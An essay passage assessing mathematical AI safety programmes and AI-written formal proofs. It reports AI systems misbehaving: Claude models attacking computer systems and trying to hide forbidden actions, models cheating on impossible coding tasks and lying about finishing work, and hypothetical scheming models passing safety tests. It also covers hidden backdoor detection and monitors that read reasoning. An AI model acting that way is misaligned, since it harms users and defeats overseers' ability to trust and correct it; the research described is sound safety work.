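Guaranteed safe AI, a programme that Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others set out in 2024, is meant to check an AI's actions, whereas debate checks its answers. The programme has three parts: a world model that describes how actions affect the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that, in the model, the AI's behaviour meets the specification.

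The programme doesn't depend on one new theorem, but an old result about gambling shows what such a proof can look like. If you bring £1 to a casino where no bet is in your favour and you can't borrow, your chance of ever reaching £1,000 is at most one in a thousand. Now imagine an AI that controls the gates of a dam. The verifier looks for a danger score that is never negative, is at least 1 whenever the dam overflows, and never rises on average from one hour to the next if the AI follows its plan. By the same argument,

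probability that the dam ever overflows ≤ danger score at the start.

The verifier has to check the condition for every state of the dam, but it doesn't have to simulate every possible future. If the score starts at one in a million, the risk is at most one in a million, however long the dam operates.

All of this is proved only for the model. Suppose the starting score is one in a million, but the model's probabilities for the next hour can be off by up to one in 10,000, perhaps because it underestimates heavy rain. After 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, the guarantee has weakened to roughly one in ten. No verifier can detect this, because the error is in the model and the verifier checks only the proof. People would have to compare the model with the real river, which is the kind of testing the proof was supposed to replace.

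This is the main objection to the programme, and it gets more serious as the AI's task gets broader. Engineers have good models of dams, but in 2023 ARIA expected that people would eventually build models that "comprehensively capture the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing". Nobody has modelled even a single town that comprehensively. A superintelligent AI would also be good at finding whatever the model left out.

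Advocates can reply that every argument for safety relies on some picture of the world, and that an explicit one is easier to criticise. They can make the model allow for a range of possible rainfall, or have the AI hand over to a simple backup when the river does something the model ruled out. These answers work well for a dam but less well for an AI that runs a company, because most of what matters there is how people will react.

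Recent work has concentrated on the parts where a good model already exists. The active projects ARIA lists under Mathematics for Safe AI include ones on verifying hardware, verifying constraint-solving programs and measuring how well AI can do formal verification. In August 2026 ARIA merged that funding area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The proofs are well established, and engineers have reused them for decades. The programme is weakest in its assumption about the world model, and the specification still has to define what counts as harm.

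### Learning without a complete model

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts from a similar difficulty. An agent can't contain an exact model of a world bigger than itself, yet most theorems about learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right. Her solution, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case expected outcome across that set.

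Suppose an agent has to get to work on time. The back road gets it there on time on 60 per cent of days. The motorway does so on somewhere between 40 and 90 per cent, depending on roadworks that the agent can't predict. The agent takes the back road because the motorway's rate could be as low as 40 per cent. A standard Bayesian agent would settle on a single figure for the motorway, perhaps 65 per cent, so it would take the motorway and could be late far more often than it expected.

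The agent must also learn which hypothesis is true. Let v be the best average reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. After T rounds, the agent's regret is

Tv − expected total reward,

and the agent counts as learning if the regret grows more slowly than T. With a regret of 10√T, for example, it falls short by 0.1 a round over the first 10,000 rounds, but by only 0.01 a round over the first million. In 2025 Alexander Appel and Kosoy proved upper and lower limits on regret for a very general version of this problem, in which an opponent can pick any probabilities that the hypothesis allows and can adapt to what the agent has done. The two limits don't meet, but they are close enough to determine exactly which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn with a regret below some fixed power of T smaller than 1.

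Appel and Kosoy's paper appeared at a leading conference on learning theory and improved the best known bounds for two problems that people outside AI safety were already studying. Most work in agent foundations has not achieved that. But the paper does not account for how much computing power the agent would need. Its assumption that some hypothesis is true is much weaker than usual, though it can be made too weak, because a hypothesis that allows any outcome provides no guarantees.

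It is harder to say whether the definitions are right. In 2021 Kosoy extended the theory to agents that are part of the world, and found that such an agent could never prefer that fewer computations take place. She pointed out that if suffering is a kind of computation, the agent couldn't have the goal of reducing it. Her agenda is still some way from a theorem that an AI of a certain kind will do what its user wants. ARIA is funding further work on it.

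### Counting the good settings

Singular learning theory is about networks that people already train. Sumio Watanabe developed it from the late 1990s to explain why standard statistics goes wrong for models such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same behaviour.

If a network with one input x and two weights outputs w₁·w₂·x, and the correct output is always 0, its error is proportional to (w₁·w₂)². This is zero when either weight is zero, so the weight settings with no error form a cross. In an ordinary, or regular, model with two parameters, the error looks more like w₁² + w₂², which is zero at only one point.

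If both weights range from −1 to 1, the settings with an error below 0.0001 form a disc covering about 0.008 per cent of the area for the regular model. For the network, they form a band around the cross covering about 5.6 per cent, some 700 times as much. As the permitted error ε shrinks, the disc's area shrinks in proportion to ε, while the band's shrinks roughly in proportion to √ε. The power of ε is called the learning coefficient, λ. It is 1/2 for the network and 1 for the regular model, since a regular model with d parameters always has λ = d/2.

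Watanabe proved that λ determines how much a model's complexity counts against it. A Bayesian learner prefers models with low free energy, which for n data points is

Fₙ = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded,

where L is the average error of the best settings on the data. The number m is 1 in a regular model and 2 in this network, because both weights give the same power of ε. With a million data points, λ log n is about 13.8 for the regular model and 6.9 for the network, and the next term lowers the network's figure by another 2.6. The network has two weights, but the theory charges it for fewer than two.

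The same formula can compare different regions of one network's settings. Suppose one region has an average error that is higher by 0.001 but a λ that is lower by 5. After 10,000 data points, its error term is 10 higher and its complexity term is 46 lower, so the learner settles in that region. After 100,000, the error term is 100 higher and the complexity term is only 58 lower, so the learner moves to the other region. A network might therefore behave quite differently in large training runs than in small ones, and safety researchers would like to predict such changes.

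Researchers have estimated λ in real networks. In 2023 Edmund Lau and colleagues published a method that estimates it by exploring settings close to those of a trained network. They checked the method on simple networks of up to 100 million parameters for which mathematicians had worked out the correct value. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues then tracked λ while training a small language model. Turning points in λ separated stages in which the model learned pairs of words, then longer phrases, then how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In 2025 Einar Urdshals and colleagues found that estimates of λ in a family of open language models were closely related to how far they could compress the models without badly harming performance.

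This is the best contact with real systems that any of the five programmes has, but the theorem's assumptions don't quite hold. The theorem describes a Bayesian learner with ever more data, whereas developers train networks by adjusting the weights a little at a time and then stop. λ also has no direct connection with safety, so an honest network and a deceptive one could have the same λ. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists ways a model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely, for instance when the kind of input changes or the reward was badly specified. Supporters hope to use the theory to choose training data that leads to the intended behaviour, which the start-up Resolution calls "patterning". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that Resolution has already extended parts of the theory with the help of a machine-written proof of the geometric theorem behind it.

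### Explanations for a program to use

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, wants to explain a network's behaviour well enough to estimate how often the network will do something testers have never seen. Suppose a network causes a disaster only when two internal signals fire together, and each fires on one input in a thousand. If the signals are independent, the disaster happens on one input in a million. ARC presumes independence until somebody finds a reason not to, such as both signals responding to the same word, and then revises the estimate. Number theorists reason similarly when they estimate how many pairs of primes differ by 2.

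ARC calls such reasoning a heuristic argument. Unlike a proof, it can be overturned by new information. In 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu listed properties that a good method for weighing these arguments should have, but they didn't find a method with all of them. The programme's central claim is therefore a conjecture, roughly that if a network does something very surprising, there is a reason for it that a computer could check.

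Neyman published an exact version in 2025. Take a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random output ends in n zeros with probability 1/2ⁿ, so you would expect about 2ⁿ of those inputs to give an output that also ends in n zeros. For n = 100 that is about 10³⁰. A circuit with no such input at all would be an astonishing coincidence. The conjecture is that one fast checking program exists which

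1. accepts some short explanation for every circuit that has no such input, and
2. rejects every possible explanation for 99 per cent of random circuits.

A counterexample would tell ARC that some structure in a network has no explanation worth looking for.

ARC has also proved theorems about backdoors. Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied an attacker who hides a backdoor in a program, so that it misbehaves on one randomly chosen trigger, and a defender who sees each input as it arrives and has to spot the trigger. They proved that a fast defender can succeed whenever the program comes from a class that a computer can learn efficiently, but that no fast defender can succeed for programs in general if a standard cryptographic assumption about scrambling code is true. The result is useful because it gives researchers a reason to focus on the kinds of program that training produces,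 rather than look for a defence that works on every program.

The record on real networks is mixed. Gabriel Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in ordinary testing of small language models. A method that modelled the network's internal signals beat plain sampling, but a method that searched for inputs likely to produce the output beat both. In 2025 ARC's researchers had a more modest goal than a full theory of explanation. They aimed to estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as one could by running the network using the same computing power.

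### Engineers who did without a theory

Sceptics can point out that nearly everything that works in deep learning came from experiments. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which made networks much easier to train, and said it worked by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. Three years later, researchers at MIT added noise that made those inputs unstable again and the method still worked about as well, so engineers had been using it successfully with the wrong explanation.

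Theory has also led to bad predictions. Classical results suggested that a network with far more parameters than training examples would memorise the examples and do badly on new ones. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image classifiers could memorise random labels, yet the same networks did well on new pictures when trained on real labels. The classical guarantees were valid but too weak to be of much use for networks of this size, and a developer who relied on the theory would have built smaller and worse networks.

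Others doubt that anybody could understand an explanation of a large network. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that people can't explain in detail how they make their own decisions, and that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a human to grasp. A terabyte of plain text would fill about 500 million pages. The article adds that it is only an assumption that any human-sized explanation exists.

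Two leading laboratories have moved some way towards this view. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems where it could measure its progress by experiment. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret, and now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

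This is partly because a complete account has proved difficult, but Lindsey also describes urgent demand for partial ones. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor them by reading it will catch less. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this, though it doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

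Anthropic's decision counts against any plan that needs people to understand a whole network first, but it matters less to the five programmes. Debate treats the AIs as black boxes, singular learning theory summarises a network in a few numbers, and ARC wants explanations that a program can use, even if they are as long as the network. The sceptics' history of deep learning is a problem for all five, because it suggests that experimenters usually get there before theorists, and that the theory then has to explain something that already exists.

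### Two new institutes

Shafi Goldwasser, the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so, have founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. RESI would count five things as progress: rigorous definitions of safety goals, accounts of what is and isn't achievable under stated assumptions, new mechanisms with useful guarantees, results on whether those guarantees still hold when people combine the mechanisms, and working demonstrations in real systems. It hopes for breakthroughs comparable to public-key encryption.

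The list is good because it includes limits as well as successes and requires both later use and contact with real machines. RESI also plans to share ideas early, unlike the Singularity Institute, which kept its lists of problems private. So far RESI is a commitment to do research. When it described its plans, it had not yet chosen the topics or leaders of its working groups. A record in cryptography also doesn't guarantee success in a field where nobody has agreed on what the attacker is trying to do.

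Jacob Tsimerman announced the other institute, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), in September 2026. Tsimerman, a number theorist, had won a Fields Medal that July and then taken leave from the University of Toronto to work on safety at OpenAI. MAISI will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI researchers. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that it has US$10 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and aims for "precise, robust, and reusable methods" of quantifying AI's risks and finding ways to address them. *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026) describes mathematics as a precise, reproducible and rigorous way to understand a technology's foundations.

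MAISI's standard is less detailed than RESI's, though its term "reusable" is close to the fourth test. MAISI's first full semester starts in January 2027, so it has no results to judge either. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, MAISI will bypass academic peer review when necessary and publish through lecture notes, blogs and other quick formats. Tsimerman sees the work as a race and says the institute would be thrilled if somebody else solved the problem before it opened.

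Skipping peer review is less reckless than it sounds, because mathematicians read one another's work long before a journal accepts it. Three capable people found the error in the debate paper by studying a public draft. But they chose to study it, and a blog post that nobody outside the institute needs may never get that attention, whereas a journal has at least one or two strangers read what it reviews. Reviewers can also ask whether a definition makes sense, which matters more in this field than whether the algebra is right. MAISI could keep most of the benefit by paying outsiders to look for flaws in its results and publishing what they find.

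### The five programmes against the four tests

| Programme | Is the proof valid? | Does the definition capture what people meant? | Do the assumptions hold of real systems? | Do later results build on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Yes, after the repair of one main theorem | Partly: it covers correct answers, not safe actions | Doubtful: needs stable arguments, consistent judges and successful training | Yes, in a clear line since 2018 |
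| Guaranteed safe AI | Yes, for the standard methods | Only if someone can specify harm | Yes for some hardware and software, no for society at large | Yes in engineering, little yet for general AI |
| Kosoy's agenda | Yes, for the theorems on regret | Unsettled: one version had consequences nobody wanted | Weaker assumptions than usual, but no limit on computing power | Some, including on problems from outside AI safety |
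| Singular learning theory | Yes | Yes for complexity, no for safety | Roughly: measurements on real networks fit, but training isn't Bayesian | Yes, in both theory and experiments |
| ARC's heuristic explanations | Yes for backdoors, but the central claim is a conjecture | Unsettled: no agreed definition of a good explanation | Tested only on small networks, with mixed results | Some, mostly by ARC itself |

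## What changes when AI systems can write and check the proofs?

Most of the theorems in the five programmes pass the first test, validity, and AI has made validity much easier to check. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, the mathematician Scott Armstrong (2026) reports that translating research mathematics into a form a computer can check went from possible to easy in six months. He and his collaborators translated a well-known theorem about fluid flow in about 48 hours and a 145-page paper of his own in about 36 hours.

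### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant such as Lean has a core program, the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Human readers skip steps that look obvious, and sometimes one of those steps is wrong. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to repair. In 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Lean's kernel has had at least one fault of its own, but people can examine a kernel far more closely than a 13-million-line proof.

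The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version that looks right but is false. It lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a meaningful statement, but nobody could prove it, so whoever wrote it would probably notice the mistake.

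A mistake that makes a statement too easy is harder to notice. Suppose the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem accidentally limited a, b and c to odd numbers. Then aⁿ + bⁿ would be even and cⁿ would be odd, so they could never be equal, and the proof would take one line. Lean would accept it, and the file could still be titled "Fermat's Last Theorem". Anthropic guarded against this by having a separate program confirm that Claude had proved the same statement that appears in Mathlib, a large library that human experts check.

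Most new theorems have no trusted copy to compare with. A company called Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Xena had not heard of anybody who had carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is good evidence because the theorem is that the list is complete, so a wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap and make the theorem false. Definitions of safety usually lack this protection, because a definition that is too weak makes "this system is safe" easier to prove.

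Lean code may also prove something other than what its paper claims. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a narrower result from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than that. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers translated into Lean by AI, carries a notice that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

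### Resolution's 112-page plan

The startup Resolution used AI agents to formalise the resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 and that singular learning theory needs. The theorem guarantees that near any of a network's best settings, a change of coordinates turns the error into a product of powers of the new coordinates, multiplied by a factor that is never zero. In singular learning theory, Watanabe uses those powers to calculate the learning coefficient λ.

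The regular model with error w₁² + w₂² shows how. If we write w₁ = u and w₂ = uv, the error becomes

u²(1 + v²).

The bracket is never zero, so only u² matters near the best setting. The new coordinates also scale areas by a factor of |u|. In general, if a coordinate appears in the error to the power 2k and in the area factor to the power h, its ratio is (h + 1)/(2k), and λ is the smallest of these ratios. Here k and h are both 1, so λ is 1. The small network's error, w₁²w₂², is already a product of powers and needs no change of coordinates, so h is 0 and λ is 1/2. A larger network may need a long series of substitutions, but Hironaka's theorem guarantees that some finite series works.

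Clark quotes the company's description of the work. A researcher and some agents first wrote two plans, a short one for people to read and a 112-page one that broke the proof into small steps and closely followed the existing literature. The researcher then put one agent in charge of the long plan, and that agent started others to work out mathematics in ordinary prose, write Lean and check that the project was on track. The work took about a week and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. The agents read about 100 billion tokens (fragments of text), most of it material they had already processed, and wrote about 300 million. Resolution estimates the cost at $135,000, or about 23 cents a line.

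Resolution says it has since used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory, and that having Hironaka's theorem in Lean lets it automate more of the theory, for example to understand sampling better. This is quick progress on the fourth test, although the only evidence so far is the company's own short account. Agents can now prove further results from the theorem and have Lean check the whole chain, which is the main gain, since nobody had doubted the theorem itself. This work has not narrowed the theory's gaps on real training and on safety.

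### Software that cannot crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The project took a few weeks, whereas such proofs used to take experts years.

It started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to see whether any of them make it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic turned the expected results of 239 existing tests into formal statements. Each states that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with

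- no crash,
- no memory-safety error, such as writing outside the memory set aside for the data, and
- no failed assertion, which is a check that the programmers wrote into the code.

Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of another proof assistant, Rocq, checked them. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

The theorems are about a model of a computer in which the program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs under Linux on RISC-V, a processor design much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. x86 is harder to model, but *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete Linux program on it. Claude also repaired some of the code before proving anything about it, so for those programs the theorem covers only the repaired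 version. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), a Russian news article, reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs.

The proofs don't show that the libraries work correctly. A photo library that always returned a blank picture could pass, as long as it never crashed. OpenNET also mentions a proof that compression code in the Linux kernel follows its published standard. That proof is closer to what users want, and it was possible because engineers had already written down what the code should do.

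Even "no crash" is an unusually convenient property to prove, because the processor's rules determine exactly what each instruction does. The proof can follow the program step by step and show, for example, that the program only ever writes to the memory set aside for it.

The software that runs a language model is ordinary code, and somebody could prove the same kind of theorem about it. That software mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and a proof that it stays within its memory would normally hold whatever the numbers were. The same proof would therefore cover both an honest model and a deceptive one of the same size. The two models differ in their numbers, which come from training and were not written by a programmer with a proof in mind. To prove that a model never helps anybody make nerve gas, people would first have to define which texts help, and that depends on what the reader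 already knows. They would then need to find a property of the model's billions of numbers that rules out all such texts, and nobody knows how to do that.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, see a similar limit in ordinary software. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but say that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

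### Research that people cannot easily supervise

AI companies hope to hand more and more alignment research to AI agents. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that this could lead people to release a dangerous AI by mistake, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. The team works at the British government's AI Security Institute and includes Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the debate approach to AI safety.

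They call a task crisp if people can verify success and experts agree on the answer, as with proving a theorem. A fuzzy task has no clear standard, but people can still easily supervise some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. They are concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and they think alignment research has many of these.

Researchers have to decide what to measure. They can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how much the results reveal about the real danger. They also have to choose which lines of research to pursue.

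A third is combining evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Ten studies test for this. A safe model always passes, and a scheming model passes each study half the time. If the studies are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about one in a thousand. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass them all. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9 per cent. Treating the studies as independent therefore gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of about 90, even if each study was done carefully and reported its own uncertainty accurately.

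Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AI agents to be harder to find, for several reasons. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents built from the same model are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce more work than people have time to review. Physicists eventually gave up the aether, the medium supposed to carry light, because experiments contradicted it. In alignment, an overconfident safety assessment might not be exposed until the dangerous AI is released.

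Bowkis and colleagues argue for the comparison with human researchers but don't measure it, which makes it the weakest part of the case. They cite models that cheated on impossible coding tasks or lied about finishing their work, but acknowledge that people can catch many such errors fairly easily now. They propose giving agents research projects that people have already finished, whose right answers are known. They also think debate would need changes before it could help, because it combines sub-claims by simple logic and has no good way to handle pieces of evidence that share a hidden weakness.

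Some of the work of building a formal theory is crisp and some is not:

| Task | How hard is it to supervise? |
|---|---|
| Proving a fixed statement | Easy: a proof assistant checks it |
| Refuting a fixed conjecture | Easy, if the counterexample is explicit |
| Translating a statement into Lean | Usually easy if it is short, hard if it needs thousands of lines of definitions |
| Choosing a definition of safety | Hard: no formal standard exists |
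| Judging whether the assumptions fit a real AI | Hard, except for narrow and well-understood systems |
| Deciding which problems matter | Hard: the answer may take decades |

The ability of AI systems to write and check proofs is a good argument for formal theory. When a safety claim rests on a theorem, people have to judge only the statement and the assumptions, however long the proof is, whereas with a thousand experiments they have to judge what each one implies and how they are related. But they gain little if the theorem's main assumption is as hard to judge as the experiments.

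AI-written proofs can also help people reject bad definitions. Soares and colleagues had to work out for themselves that their shutdown agent might build an arm to press its own button. Researchers can now ask AI systems to prove the most alarming consequence of any definition they are considering. If a system succeeds, people can check the proof and decide whether they object to the consequence. If many systems fail, that is weaker evidence in favour of the definition, because they may all have overlooked the same thing.

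### Theorems and understanding

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September 2026, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They agree that AI can now solve major open problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They write that the solution of a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce solutions too fast for any of this to happen.

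An extreme case followed in December, when Bhatt and Kollár (2026), in *Resolutions*, posted some 4.5 million lines of Lean that an anonymous person had sent them. The code proves versions of Hironaka's theorem for number systems that his proof doesn't cover, where mathematicians had proved only special cases. The code took several days to compile on their computer. A language model wrote explanations of some of the results, but Bhatt and Kollár had only glanced at these and didn't guarantee that they were correct or matched the code.

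Timothy Nguyen, whose account of rigour in AI separates understanding a system from making it work, thinks the medallists' objections will seem less convincing over time. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding and proof have always changed. Mathematicians came to accept symbolic calculation, then proofs by computer, then a classification of finite simple groups too long for any one person to understand fully. They also routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. In the same post, Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have for decades rewarded people for producing papers.

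In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) objects that some mathematicians mainly want to understand and others mainly want to solve problems, and that neither attitude is wrong. He says his view is very similar to that of Jacob Tsimerman, the founder of MAISI, who also didn't sign the letter.

For AI safety, Nguyen's reply works better for proofs than for statements. An engineer can rely on a theorem without following its proof, but has to understand its statement and assumptions to know whether it applies to a given machine. Understanding the proof also helps when an assumption fails. Clausius and Thomson could keep Carnot's limit on steam engines because they saw which parts of the argument depended on the false theory of heat. A proof assistant can help here by showing which steps fail when someone weakens an assumption, but somebody still has to think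 of a better assumption.

The number of theorems was never a very good measure of a field's maturity, but it used to be more informative. When Open Philanthropy compared MIRI's output with that of a graduate student in 2016, each theorem took a capable person weeks or months, and that person had presumably thought the question worth the effort. Anybody with a large enough budget can now have AI agents prove thousands of theorems about variations on the off-switch game without making a real off switch any safer. The Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about mathematics as a whole. It says that theorem production has been the main measure of achievement for decades but is no longer enough, and it recommends giving more credit for new questions, clear explanations and work on shared libraries.

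A shared library lets others build on a result, but it can also spread a bad definition. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support formalising mathematics on a large scale but warn that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

Counting later results has also become a less reliable test of a theory's maturity. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses 29,500 intermediate theorems, and AI agents could build equally deep mathematics on a definition of safety that nobody should accept. Later results are better evidence when they come from people who had no part in the original work and needed the theory for their own purposes.
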